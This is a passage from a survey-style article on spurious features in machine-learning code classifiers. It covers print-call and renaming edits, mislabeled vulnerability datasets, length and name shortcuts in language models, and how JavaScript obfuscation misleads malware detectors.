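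In an earlier experiment, reported in *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Rabin and Alipour (2020) also wrapped code in a try-catch block, which intercepts errors. On the smallest dataset, this changed 47% of code2vec's predictions, while adding an unused string changed 40%. Neither experiment inserted a print call. The unused string is the closest to one, since it also adds a harmless line containing text.

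### Inserting a print call

Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, did test print calls, again on the task of naming Java methods. In their opening example, code2seq correctly names a method `indexOfTarget`, but predicts `search` once the method contains a few logging statements. They measured how much each edit lowered F1, computed over the words in the method name. Before the edits, F1 was 37.8 for seq2seq, a network that reads the code as a sequence of tokens, and 41.4 for code2seq, which receives paths through the syntax tree. Each edit had one free slot, such as the text that the print call displays, which the researchers filled either at random or with the token that their search found most damaging. The table shows the points of F1 lost.

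| Edit | seq2seq, random | seq2seq, worst found | code2seq, random | code2seq, worst found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a print call | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Add code that never runs | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Wrap the method in try-catch | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

For code2seq, the print call lowered F1 more than any of the other seven edits. A print call with random text lowered it by 3.8 points, and choosing the text lowered it by another 6.4, so the network was more sensitive to the text than to the call itself. These figures can't be compared with the percentages from Rabin and colleagues, because F1 hardly changes when one wrong name replaces another, while a count of changed predictions includes every such case.

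An inserted line also makes the program longer and shifts everything after it. CodeBERT reads at most 512 tokens, so a print call at the top of a long function could push the last line past that limit. Comparing several insertions helps to separate these effects from the effect of the inserted tokens themselves. Code2seq's performance dropped more after a print call was added than after code that never runs was added, which suggests that something about the print call itself mattered. Seq2seq's performance dropped less with the print call than with the code that never runs, so there is no sign that `print` plays a special role in that network.

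Adding a print call changes what a program does, because it displays something. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a test of automated program repair, inserts `System.out.println("log")` as the first statement of a Java method. This is safe because the tests check the value the method returns, not what it displays. In a test of a malware detector, the new line must likewise not affect whether the script does harm.

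Researchers have also tested vulnerability detectors with controlled edits. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that performance dropped by an average of 1.3% after expanding a branch's condition and 15.8% after negating it, which also moves blocks of code. The average drop for UniXcoder, a network similar to CodeBERT, was only 0.1%. *SoK* (2025) compared six large language models with a smaller transformer and found little correlation between a detector's accuracy on unchanged code and its resistance to edits.

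If a detector still classifies code correctly after testers edit it, the result applies only to the edits they tried. A detector may work after every renaming and still depend on a comment style that nobody changed.

### Searching for shortcut rules

Automated search both generates and tests guesses about which patterns a classifier uses. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for classifiers of English text, starting with a trained classifier and its labeled training data. A language model reads samples of the data without the labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small piece of code that returns true or false. For pairs of sentences, one pattern might be "the second sentence contains *never*". The method then uses statistical tests to keep the patterns that are associated with a label, provided the association also appears in a separate part of the data.

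The rules found so far describe only the data, so the next step tests the classifier on examples where a rule holds but its usual label would be wrong. If the classifier outputs that label more often on these examples than on examples without the pattern, the rule moves on to the causal check. A language model edits the text to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a different language model checks the edit. Ravuru and Srivastava count a rule as confirmed if the edits lower the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

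They tried this on classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The search produced ten rules, mostly about negation and words that both sentences share. The causal check confirmed nine of them for BERT, a widely used language encoder, and six for RoBERTa, a later version with the same basic design. Both models were trained on the same data, so the same correlations were available to them. One rule failed the check for both models, even though the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when it held. Counting words in the training data would have ranked that rule near the top.

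The method can only find patterns that a short true-or-false test can detect, which excludes topic and style. Its edits can also change more than the pattern. When several rules applied to one text, the language model removed all the matching patterns together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on the effect of each. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

None of these experiments used source code, and a method that works on English sentences may not work on code. Writing the rules should be easier for code, because a parser can check exactly whether a program imports a library. The edits will probably be harder, because the language model would have to remove an import from a malicious script and leave the script just as malicious. We can't tell from Ravuru and Srivastava's audit how often that would succeed. *Demystifying What Code Summarization Models Learned*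 (2023) describes an older, related method for code. It extracts patterns that code2vec and code2seq have learned, then alters the statements at the core of each pattern. These edits easily changed the models' predictions.

### The tests on one script

The invented naive Bayes model from the previous section is useful here because its weights are known. It considers only whether a script imports a network library and whether it contains a print call. The script is the one from the beginning:

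```python
import requests
reply = requests.get("https://example.org/status")
print(reply.status_code)
```

With equal priors, the model gives these probabilities:

| Version | Probability of "malicious" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 44% | benign |
| Without the print call | 88% | malicious |
| Without the import | 9% | benign |
| Without either | 46% | benign |

LIME would recover both features. If all four versions count equally, the linear fit gives the import a weight of +0.39 and the print call a weight of −0.40.

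Program reduction goes wrong when the verdict is the classifier's default, because the surviving tokens then mean very little. Here, the model classifies almost any fragment as benign if the import is missing, so the algorithm can delete nearly everything. If it splits the script into equal halves and tests the pieces from first to last, it ends with only the web address, a token that has no weight in the model.

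A controlled edit shows that the classifier uses the print call. Replacing the call with `sys.stdout.write`, as in the earlier rewrite, changes the verdict to "malicious". Renaming `reply` correctly has no effect, because the model ignores variable names.

With its last line deleted, the script is still labeled malicious, at 88%. Reduction works this time and leaves `import requests`, which LIME also identifies. The script no longer has a print call, and this is part of the reason for the label, but neither method can show it because both only remove tokens. Only an insertion, such as the added print call in the previous section, reveals it.

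A rule search needs the whole collection of 2,000 scripts. The rule "contains a print call" would pass the statistical filter, because the odds of being benign are nine times as high for scripts that have one. The model labels as benign all 100 malicious scripts with a print call and about 40% of those without one (if print calls and imports are independent within each class). The edit with `sys.stdout.write` then lowers the probability of "benign" from 56% to 12%, which confirms the rule for this script, but the check would have to include many others.

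### What a result can prove

LIME weights and reduced programs are evidence about a single input. Reduction finds tokens that are sufficient for a prediction, whereas removing or replacing one token shows whether the prediction depends on it in that context. The two tests can therefore give different results without either being wrong.

A claim about how a classifier behaves across many inputs needs evidence from many programs. Lists of key tokens, counts of changed predictions and confirmed rules provide such evidence, as does trigger inversion, which searches for a token sequence that pushes many inputs toward one label. A baseline trained only on word counts shows how well a classifier could perform with such features, but not whether a particular network uses them.

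A token that a classifier depends on is not necessarily spurious. Ravuru and Srivastava ran a control on movie reviews, where words of praise go with positive labels. Their statistical filter accepted such words as candidate shortcuts, but the causal check tested 13 of them across two datasets and confirmed none. An edit that removes "wonderful" but keeps the review positive has to express the praise in some other way, which the classifier presumably also recognized. The check could distinguish shortcuts from legitimate evidence only because it included a judgment, made here by a language model, of what counts as a positive review.

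For code, the subject knowledge that Eisenstein calls for is knowing what makes a program harmful or vulnerable. Replacing `print` with `sys.stdout.write` leaves the script harmless, so if the verdict changes, the classifier was using `print` as a spurious feature. In the division example, deleting a check for zero may create the vulnerability that the detector should find, in which case the verdict should change. Sometimes knowing how a dataset was made is enough to identify spurious features. *Beyond True or False* (2026) uses programs from Juliet, a collection of artificial vulnerabilities, and first removes hints to the right answer, including comments marked "FLAW" and print calls whose text revealed the label. A detector that relied on those strings could pass every consistency test on Juliet but be useless on software whose flaws nobody has marked.

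## Vulnerability detection: high scores from word counts alone

Comments that mark a flaw are an obvious leak, and researchers can delete them. Datasets of vulnerabilities from real software are harder to clean, and a classifier can score well on some of them without detecting any vulnerabilities. Risse and colleagues showed this with the word-count model from the first section.

Risse and colleagues began by surveying 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection, published in leading journals and conferences between 2020 and 2024. In 88% of these papers, the task was to decide whether a single function contains a vulnerability. The most popular datasets were BigVul and Devign, which each appeared in 36 papers and consist mainly of C code from open-source projects. They tested their model on both, and on a newer dataset called DiverseVul.

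| Dataset | Labeled vulnerable | F1, flagging everything | F1, word counts | F1, best published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

The third column is calculated from the second and gives the score of a program that labels every function vulnerable. On BigVul, a classifier using only word counts scored far higher than that program and came within 0.10 of the best published model. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

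The word counts' F1 score on Devign is less impressive than it looks, because flagging every function as vulnerable scores higher. Accuracy is more useful there, since the two classes are almost the same size. Labeling every function secure would give an accuracy of about 52%, while the word counts reached 63% and the best published model 68%.

The word-count model scored poorly on DiverseVul, with an F1 of 0.11. Low recall alone could explain that score, so it doesn't show that word counts are useless. Risse and colleagues suggest that the dataset may contain fewer features for a classifier to exploit, but they don't consider this proven. The best published model, a transformer called CodeT5, found information about the labels that the word-count model missed. That information could be real evidence of vulnerabilities or shortcuts that depend on word order.

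### Labels that a single function can't justify

Risse and colleagues also checked the labels. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours reviewing 300 functions labeled vulnerable, 100 from each dataset. For each function, they read the patch that had changed it and any published report of the flaw. Only 151 of the functions were the source of a vulnerability: 39 in BigVul, 47 in Devign and 65 in DiverseVul.

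Most of the errors come from the way the datasets' creators assigned labels. If a security patch changed a function, they labeled the earlier version of that function vulnerable. But fixing a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, may mean passing the buffer's size to a function as an extra argument. The patch then also changes every harmless function that calls it. These changes account for 48% of the wrong labels in the BigVul sample. In Devign, 54% of the wrong labels arose because its creators found security patches by searching developers' notes for keywords, and the search also returned patches that fixed no vulnerability.

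These errors limit the score of any detector that flags only real vulnerabilities. If only 39% of the functions labeled vulnerable in BigVul are vulnerable, a perfect detector would have a recall of 0.39 and an F1 of at most 0.56. The 39% comes from a small sample, but even if half of the labels were right, the limit would be 0.67. A classifier using only word counts scored 0.86, and the best published model scored 0.96. Classifiers can only reach such scores by reproducing many of the wrong labels, so these two must have learned something about which functions security patches tend to change.

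The researchers then found that none of the flaws in the 151 vulnerable functions could be recognized from the function alone. Usually the flaw depended on what another function does or on which arguments a caller can pass, as in the division example from the first section. Their rules made this result somewhat more likely, because they counted only the function as vulnerable when a check in either the function or its caller would have fixed the flaw.

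For 82 of 90 functions labeled secure, Risse and colleagues could also construct a context in which the function would be vulnerable. One was `HTTP_Clone`, from the web cache Varnish. In a short program they wrote around it, the function follows an invalid pointer, which crashes the program. A looser definition of "vulnerable", such as "could be dangerous if misused", would not fix the task, because it would also cover nearly all the functions labeled secure.

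When they present their results, Risse and colleagues say they have not proved that leading models rely on spurious features, only that the datasets can be exploited in this way. Later in the paper, they call spurious correlations "the only plausible explanation" for the high scores. The earlier, more cautious claim is better supported, because two models can get similar scores by different methods. A function's code can also provide some inconclusive evidence of whether it is vulnerable. For example, a function that copies data without checking its length is more likely to be vulnerable than one that copies nothing, much as a network import is weak evidence of malice. But such evidence can hardly explain an F1 of 0.96 when most secure functions would also be vulnerable in the wrong context.

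### Length as a shortcut

Word counts reveal a function's length. Steenhoek, Sharmin and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?*, counted statements where common bugs can occur, such as memory allocations, array accesses and additions. In BigVul, vulnerable functions had 146 on average and non-vulnerable functions had 50. In Devign, the averages were 104 and 86. The gap is widest in BigVul, where word counts worked best. Much of it probably reflects length, since longer functions contain more of almost everything.

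Researchers have since built datasets with better labels, and some detectors now also receive code from outside the function. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026), which also uses such code, reports that 86% of "vulnerable" labels are correct in PrimeVul, 91% in CleanVul and 92% in TitanVul. Even with cleaner labels, longer functions are more likely to be labeled vulnerable. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) sorts PrimeVul's training functions into five groups by length and finds that 0.27% of functions in the shortest group are labeled vulnerable, compared with 9.38% in the longest, a 35-fold difference.

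A long function has more places for a mistake, but its length doesn't show whether it contains one. If a developer fixes a flaw by adding a missing check, the function gets longer, and a detector that relies on length will score the repaired version as riskier than the original.

Large language models may have the same weakness. *SoK* found that their F1 for detecting vulnerabilities rose with function length in C, C++ and Java. This rise could be a side effect of the data, because F1 tends to be higher where more of the functions are vulnerable. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*. They trained a classifier using only code metrics, which are standard measures of properties such as size and complexity. It performed as well as the leading language models of the time. When they changed the value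 of a metric, the language models' predictions tended to shift by a corresponding amount.

### Earlier evidence from neural detectors

Other researchers had found shortcuts in individual detectors before the word-count study. Arp and colleagues examined VulDeePecker, a recurrent network that looks for buffer errors in short code snippets. Its dataset has 39,757 snippets, 26% of them labeled vulnerable. Some buffer sizes occurred almost only in safe snippets. For example, 115 of the 116 32-character buffers were in safe code.

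VulDeePecker could not use those exact sizes because its preprocessing replaces numbers with placeholders such as `INT1`, which also makes it impossible to tell whether the data fit into the buffer. An attribution method nevertheless ranked `INT1` among the ten most important tokens in 71% of the snippets, and an opening bracket in 61%. Arp and colleagues concluded that the network was combining artifacts of the dataset.

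Their comparison with a simpler model is more convincing than the token ranking, since brackets are common in any code. They trained a linear classifier on runs of three tokens, with no information about where in the snippet each run occurred. At a false positive rate of 2.9%, this classifier found 96% of the vulnerable snippets, while VulDeePecker, with 18 times as many parameters, found 82%. There is little reason to think that VulDeePecker relied on the logic of the code if a model that could not use that logic performed better.

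*Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) tested VulDeePecker on real-world code. Its precision was 86.9% in the original VulDeePecker paper but 11.1% on the new data, and retraining raised it only to 17.7%. The study also found that up to 68% of the data behind earlier detectors were duplicates, so a model could score well by recognizing functions it had seen in training.

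The spacing of the code may also have acted as a shortcut. LineVul, a detector based on CodeBERT, had a published F1 of 0.91 on BigVul. When Steenhoek and colleagues retrained it with exactly one space between tokens, it scored 0.39. Other training details may have contributed to the drop. Spacing can't explain why word counts score well, because they contain no information about spacing.

*Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (Rahman, Ceka and colleagues, 2024) used names from the training data to test three transformers, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder. One test replaced the variable names in vulnerable functions with names common in safe functions, and vice versa. Another inserted calls to library functions typical of the opposite class where they would never run. Neither change affects what the program does. The table shows the F1 scores.

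| Change to the test functions | CodeBERT, Devign | CodeBERT, BigVul | UniXcoder, Devign | UniXcoder, BigVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Random variable names | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Variable names typical of the other class | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Random code that never runs | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Library calls typical of the other class | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

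Random names made little difference, so a tester who tried only those would have concluded that the detectors ignore names. In one example, CodeBERT gave a function with a memory leak a 95% probability of being vulnerable, and 23% after the renaming. The leak was still there. These are deliberately unfavorable tests, and such combinations of names should be rare in ordinary code. (Rahman and colleagues went on to develop a form of causal training as a remedy.)

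### Removing the flaw

A good detector should also change its verdict when someone repairs the flaw. Consider these two lines of C:

```c
char small[10];
memcpy(small, source, 40);
```

If a program copies 40 bytes into a space for 10, reducing the space to 9 keeps the flaw, while increasing it to 40 removes it. Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, made both kinds of edit for ten types of vulnerability and ran five detectors on the results. Edits that kept the flaw changed only about 2% of predictions. After edits that removed it, the detectors still classified the code as vulnerable in about 84% of cases. LineVul's predictions never changed in either test, so their stability when the flaw remained was not evidence of quality.

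Das and colleagues also measured the effect of adding an empty print statement to the start of every function. Recall fell by 18% for ReVeal, a network that takes the program as a graph whose nodes are statements. It fell by less than 1% for DeepWukong, which uses only the dependencies between statements, and did not fall for DeepDFA, which tracks only how data move through a function. The print statement adds a node to ReVeal's graph but barely changes the input to the other two.

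Adding a condition that can never be true reduced recall by 29% for DeepWukong and 21% for ReVeal. Das and colleagues found a likely cause in the training data, a largely artificial collection called SARD. In 326 of its files, the "repaired" version of a flaw contains such a condition, for example `if (5 != 5)`. The networks had apparently learned to treat an impossible condition as a sign of a fix. ReVeal reacted similarly to both insertions on the two open-source projects that make up Devign, so the problem is not limited to artificial data.

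### Misleading names and language models

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) use the term "lexical superstition" for a model's tendency to give too much weight to the words in names when the code itself contains the answer. In September 2026 they published tests of four large language models and several smaller models. They renamed only functions and variables defined inside each snippet, so the programs behaved as before. One version used placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`, and another used names from an unrelated program.

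In one task, the models had to decide whether a short description matched a piece of code. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78% | 68% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 80% | 68% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94% | 88% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 91% | 85% | 73% |

Uninformative names lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 percentage points, and misleading ones by 17 to 23. Placeholders had less effect when the models had to complete a program. Three models did 2% to 6% worse than with the original names, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better. Misleading names reduced success by 17% to 34%.

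A good name is real evidence of what a function does, so the drop with placeholders is not necessarily a fault. Another test separates the effect of missing information from that of misleading information. The models had to choose between the correct description of a program and a description of the program that the misleading names came from. With placeholders, every model except GPT-3.5-turbo chose correctly about 99% of the time. With misleading names, those models' accuracy fell to between 73% and 79%. They could work out the answer from the code, but the names often led them to the wrong one. In one completion task, GPT-3.5-turbo received the start of a program that calculates how far numbers lie from their average, under the misleading name `even_odd_count`. It continued the program by counting even and odd numbers.

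Names had little influence when the answer was easy to find in the code. Shen and colleagues selected 317 variables whose type was clear from nearby lines and asked three models to identify the type. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by at most 3.2 points, and no change was statistically significant. If the same holds for vulnerability detection, names could have a large influence there, since it is often impossible to tell from a function alone whether it is vulnerable. But none of the tasks involved vulnerabilities. The models date from 2024 or earlier, the snippets were short, and the misleading names were a stress test, which gives little evidence of how often such failures happen in practice.

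Another fair objection is that people also rely on names. Shen and colleagues cite research in which descriptive names helped programmers find certain defects faster and misleading cues gave them a false first impression. They are concerned with whether a model corrects its first impression when the code contradicts it, but they don't want models to ignore names. A programmer in doubt can read the documentation or use other tools, which the models in these experiments could not do.

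### Frontier models in 2026

More recent models still have trouble basing their verdicts on the flaw itself, though the tests described here do not show that keywords are the cause. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (September 2026), Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 68 models on pairs of functions, each made up of a vulnerable function and its patched version. A model had to flag the vulnerable version and clear the patched one. The table shows the results for three frontier models on 1,000 pairs.

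| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 53% | 18% | 4% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 53% | 27% | 2% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 82% | 5% | 2% | 0.67 |

Flagging every function would also give an F1 of 0.67. Each of the three models gave both versions the same verdict in at least 70% of the pairs. When the verdicts differed, they were usually right, so the patch had some influence. But 64 of the 68 models gave identical verdicts more often than they would have if they had judged each version independently. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the verdicts depend on the text the two versions share.

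Shortcuts would produce this pattern, because a patch usually leaves most names and the approximate length of a function unchanged. Missing context could also produce it, because the models again received only single functions. An additional experiment with six small open models suggests that missing context is not the whole explanation. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations. For pairs of equal length, it ranked the vulnerable version above the patched one 78% of the time, compared with 64% for a baseline that used only word frequencies. The models' own verdicts, scored the same way on all pairs, were right 50% to 57% of the time. The functions therefore did contain usable information, although the classifier may mainly have recognized the kind of code that patches add.

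On another benchmark, with 150 samples, the models did better but still raised many false alarms. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 found 91% of the vulnerabilities and wrongly flagged 36% of the safe samples. GPT-5.4 found 74% and wrongly flagged 33%, while Codex 5.3 found 82% and wrongly flagged 15%.

Text around the code can also affect the verdict. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, kept the code the same and varied the information that came with it, such as the author's job title, the wording of the task or the result of an earlier scan. This affected all eight language models they tested. Alarming information made the models flag more of both the vulnerable and the safe code, while their precision barely changed. The models often switched to "vulnerable" without identifying the flaw.

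None of these 2026 tests changed only the names or keywords in a function, which is how Rahman and colleagues tested the older detectors, and the makers of the tested models have since released newer ones. Results on isolated functions may also underestimate what a model can do with a whole program. Shahriar and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.6 discovered 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, 14 of them serious. A model that relied only on spurious features would be unlikely to find these, but the count leaves out false alarms and the flaws that the model missed.

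## Malicious scripts and apps: detecting obfuscation instead of harm

Unlike programmers who introduce vulnerabilities by mistake, malware authors try to avoid notice, and many obfuscate their code, rewriting it to be hard to read without changing what it does. If most malicious scripts in a training set are obfuscated and most benign ones are not, a classifier can score well by detecting obfuscation rather than malicious behavior.

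Legitimate companies obfuscate code too. *CASCADE* (2025), which describes Google's tool for undoing obfuscation, gives proprietary algorithms and IP addresses as examples of what they want to protect. JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages, is particularly exposed because a website sends its source code to every visitor's browser. Many sites also minify their scripts, removing spaces and comments and shortening names so that pages load faster. Here is one function in three forms:

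```javascript
// Original
function showPrice(price) {
    alert("Total: " + price);
}

// Minified
function showPrice(a){alert("Total: "+a)}

// Obfuscated
var t=["\x54\x6f\x74\x61\x6c\x3a\x20","alert"];
function showPrice(a){window[t[1]](t[0]+a)}
```

All three display the same message. The last one encodes "Total" as character codes and stores `alert` as a string in a list. A classifier that counts words now receives `x54` and `window`, which have no bearing on whether the function does harm.

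### Transformed code on ordinary websites

In *Statically Detecting JavaScript Obfuscation and Minification Techniques in the Wild*, Moog, Demmel and colleagues (2021) studied how often this happens. They transformed 21,000 ordinary scripts with ten techniques and trained a classifier to label scripts as regular, minified or obfuscated. It was about 99% accurate on held-out scripts. They then ran it on two benign and three malicious collections.

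| Collection | Scripts | Minified or obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 most popular websites, 2020 | 46,238 | 68.6% |
| 10,000 most downloaded npm packages, 2020 | 51,053 | 8.7% |
| Malware from Germany's federal cybersecurity office, 2017 | 36,475 | 28.9% |
| Exploit kits, 2015–2017 | 4,514 | 65.9% |
| Hynek Petrak's malware collection, 2015–2017 | 29,484 | 73.1% |

Of the 10,000 websites, 89.4% had at least one transformed script. A rule that treats all transformed code as malicious would flag more than two thirds of the scripts on popular websites and miss 71% of the German malware. (The malware figures are probably too low. Moog and colleagues read 100 malicious scripts that their classifier had called regular, and 57 of them had scrambled names but an otherwise normal structure.)

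The benign and malicious collections differ more in how the code was transformed than in how often. Almost all the transformed website scripts were minified, and only 0.4% of website scripts counted as obfuscated. A second classifier estimated which techniques each transformed script used. Its average confidence that a script had scrambled names was 25% to 37% for the malicious collections and about 6% for the websites. For scrambled strings, it was 17% to 21% for the malicious collections and less than 3.3% for the websites. These confidence scores are only a rough guide to how many scripts use each technique. The age of the malware doesn't explain the gap, because archived copies of popular websites show the same preference for minification back to 2015.

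In these collections, then, traces of a string scrambler are associated with malicious code, and traces of a minifier with benign code. The way researchers gather their scripts can widen this difference. The detector in *SCORE* (2024) classifies Python, Bash and Perl scripts. Its benign examples come from newly installed cloud machines and from GitHub projects with at least 1,000 stars, where programmers want others to read their code. Obfuscation is more common among its malicious examples.

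Researchers have long known that obfuscation is weak evidence of malice. *ScriptNet* (2019) reports that Charlie Curtsinger and colleagues compared obfuscation in malicious and benign JavaScript when they built ZOZZLE, a 2011 detector. They found very similar distributions and concluded that obfuscation alone can't identify malicious code. But a machine-learning algorithm will still use obfuscation if it separates the classes in the training data.

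### Training sets biased on purpose

Ren, Qiang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of Obfuscation*, tested this directly. They took about 42,600 malicious scripts from malware collections and 215,000 benign ones from a public dataset and popular websites, then processed them with six obfuscators. One scrambled names and strings, one rearranged the order in which code appears, one added code that never runs, and two made the script resist debugging or reformatting. The sixth was a minifier, which they count as an obfuscator. They kept 21,000 malicious and 21,000 benign scripts that all six could process.

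They tested four detectors that receive increasingly detailed information about a script. CUJO uses short runs of tokens. JAST uses short runs of elements from the syntax tree, which represents the code's grammatical structure. ZOZZLE combines such elements with the text they contain. JSTAP also tracks how data and control pass from one statement to another. All four used a random forest to classify the script.

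In the first experiment, Ren and colleagues trained each detector on 20,000 scripts as collected and tested it on others before and after obfuscation. CUJO's false positive rate rose from 13.5% to an average of 80.4%, and JAST's from 0.2% to 21.5%. The other two detectors missed more malicious scripts, with ZOZZLE's false negative rate rising from 0.6% to 10.0% and JSTAP's from 0.5% to 22.3%. Obfuscation can therefore make benign code look malicious to a classifier, but it can also hide the features a detector uses to identify malicious code.

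For the second experiment, they built two kinds of training set: one with all the malicious scripts and none of the benign ones obfuscated, and one with the reverse. They repeated this for each obfuscator, always testing with the one used in training, and averaged the results. The table shows how many scripts of each kind JSTAP classified correctly.

| Test scripts | Trained with only malicious scripts obfuscated | Trained with only benign scripts obfuscated |
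|---|---|---|
| Plain benign | 100% | 22.4% |
| Obfuscated benign | 18.6% | 100% |
| Plain malicious | 14.0% | 100% |
| Obfuscated malicious | 100% | 14.3% |

In the middle column, JSTAP made no mistakes on plain benign scripts, which looked like the benign half of its training data. It flagged 81.4% of the obfuscated benign scripts as malicious, although obfuscation hadn't changed what they did. It missed 86% of the plain malicious scripts, where the harmful code was easier to see, but caught every obfuscated one. A program that detected only obfuscation would have accuracies of 100%, 0%, 0% and 100% on these four groups, close to JSTAP's 100%, 18.6%, 14% and 100%.

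The usual test on held-out data would contain only the kinds of script in the first and last rows, and JSTAP would get a perfect score. With equal numbers of all four kinds, its accuracy is 58%, a little better than a coin toss. The right-hand column shows nearly the reverse pattern, because there JSTAP had learned to treat obfuscation as a sign that a script was harmless.

The other detectors did no better on obfuscated benign scripts, classifying only 14% to 20% of them correctly. Their results varied more on plain malicious scripts, of which JAST detected 24%, ZOZZLE 55% and CUJO 83%. CUJO's higher score could still reflect obfuscation rather than malice, because "plain" only means that Ren and colleagues had added no obfuscation of their own. Many of the malicious scripts were already obfuscated when they were collected.

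The averages may also hide large differences between obfuscators. JAST's score on obfuscated benign scripts was 16.7%, which is what five complete failures and one complete success would average.

No real training set is this lopsided, and Ren and colleagues call both versions extreme. The experiment shows what these detectors learn when obfuscation separates the classes perfectly, but not how strong the bias has to be before a detector starts to rely on obfuscation. The first experiment, which used scripts as collected, is better evidence about ordinary training data, and its errors were smaller for every detector except CUJO.

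### Retraining and larger models

An obvious response is to add obfuscated scripts to both the benign and malicious training data. Ren and colleagues tested the most favorable case, in which the same obfuscator had processed every training and test script. On average, JSTAP's false-negative rate fell to 0.5% and its false-positive rate to 1.0%, and JAST and ZOZZLE did equally well. CUJO also improved but still missed 13.7% of the malicious scripts.

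The improvement didn't carry over when they trained on scripts from one obfuscator and tested on scripts from another. Across all 30 combinations, the error rates were about the same as without retraining. For retraining to help, a defender would have to know in advance which obfuscators attackers will use.

Code encoders did no better. Ren and colleagues used CodeBERT and two similar networks, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder, to turn each script into a vector, and trained a random forest on the vectors. CodeBERT's false positive rate was 0.3% on the scripts as collected. After obfuscation, the rate averaged 77.5% for CodeBERT and 75.9% and 69.4% for the other two. Minification raised CodeBERT's rate only to 3.7%, but each of the other five obfuscators raised it above 80%, and the one that scrambled names and strings raised it to 98%.

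This suggests that ordinary training data teach an encoder-based classifier to connect obfuscation with malice, since nobody had biased these data on purpose. However, Ren and colleagues used the encoders as Microsoft had published them and didn't test whether fine-tuning on a mixture of obfuscated scripts would give a better result.

Their explanation is that the features capture "shallow differences in code" and not what makes a script malicious. To support this, they compared JSTAP's ten most important features after training on plain scripts with the ten after training on obfuscated scripts, and found no overlap. The top feature was a pattern typical of using part of an object when JSTAP was trained on plain scripts, and of defining an object when it was trained on obfuscated ones. They also measured distances between the average feature vectors of groups of scripts. Obfuscated benign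 and obfuscated malicious scripts were closer to each other than either group was to its plain version.

The distances are the stronger evidence. An obfuscator that moves strings into lists changes the syntax tree of every script, so even a good syntax-based detector would need different features afterward. But if obfuscation moves a script farther than the distance between benign and malicious scripts, a classifier trained without obfuscated scripts has little chance of classifying it correctly. The low error rates after retraining show that obfuscated scripts still contain some usable difference between the classes. Whether that difference concerns harm is unclear, because the benign and malicious scripts came from different sources, as in the Android experiment by Arp and colleagues.

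Obfuscation also hid malicious scripts from commercial products. Ren and colleagues submitted scripts to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines, and examined the results from eight of the most accurate. On average, these engines missed 0.8% of the malicious scripts before obfuscation and between 34% and 51% afterward, depending on the obfuscator. They rarely flagged obfuscated benign scripts, so they mostly did not mistake obfuscation for malice, although one obfuscator caused false positive rates above 13% in four engines. Some of these products look for known text patterns, which fail when the text changes, regardless of what a classifier has learned.

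### Detectors built to withstand obfuscation

The same group designed *JSRevealer* (Ren, Qiang and colleagues, 2023) to be less sensitive to such changes. The detector splits a script's syntax tree into short paths and records which ones involve the same variable. A neural network turns each path into a vector. The detector discards unusual paths and sorts the rest into 21 groups, which are meant to represent types of behavior. It then classifies the script by how much weight falls into each group.

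JSRevealer's F1 was 99.4% on scripts as collected and averaged 84.8% on scripts obfuscated with four tools. CUJO, ZOZZLE, JAST and JSTAP scored between 62% and 66% on the obfuscated scripts. Adding information about shared variables reduced the average false positive rate on obfuscated scripts from 61.7% to 16.2%.

That is real progress, but a false-alarm rate of 16.2% is still far too high for screening web traffic. JSRevealer also missed 15.2% of the obfuscated malicious scripts. If one obfuscated script in 1,000 were malicious, JSRevealer would raise about 190 false alarms for every malicious script it found. Even that estimate may be optimistic, because Ren and colleagues chose the number of groups by checking which one worked best on scripts from the same four tools. JSTAP, an older detector, was more accurate than JSRevealer with two of the four tools, reaching 98.8% on one that mainly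 renames variables.

More recent systems try to recover what obfuscation has hidden. *JSHint* restores the calls a script makes to the browser's built-in functions, and *Breaking Obfuscation* (2025) uses a language model to help recover the code before classification.

### Signs of innocence in Android apps

A classifier can also learn features typical of harmless software and flag programs that lack them. The `print` call in the invented example was such a feature, and logging in Android apps is a real one.

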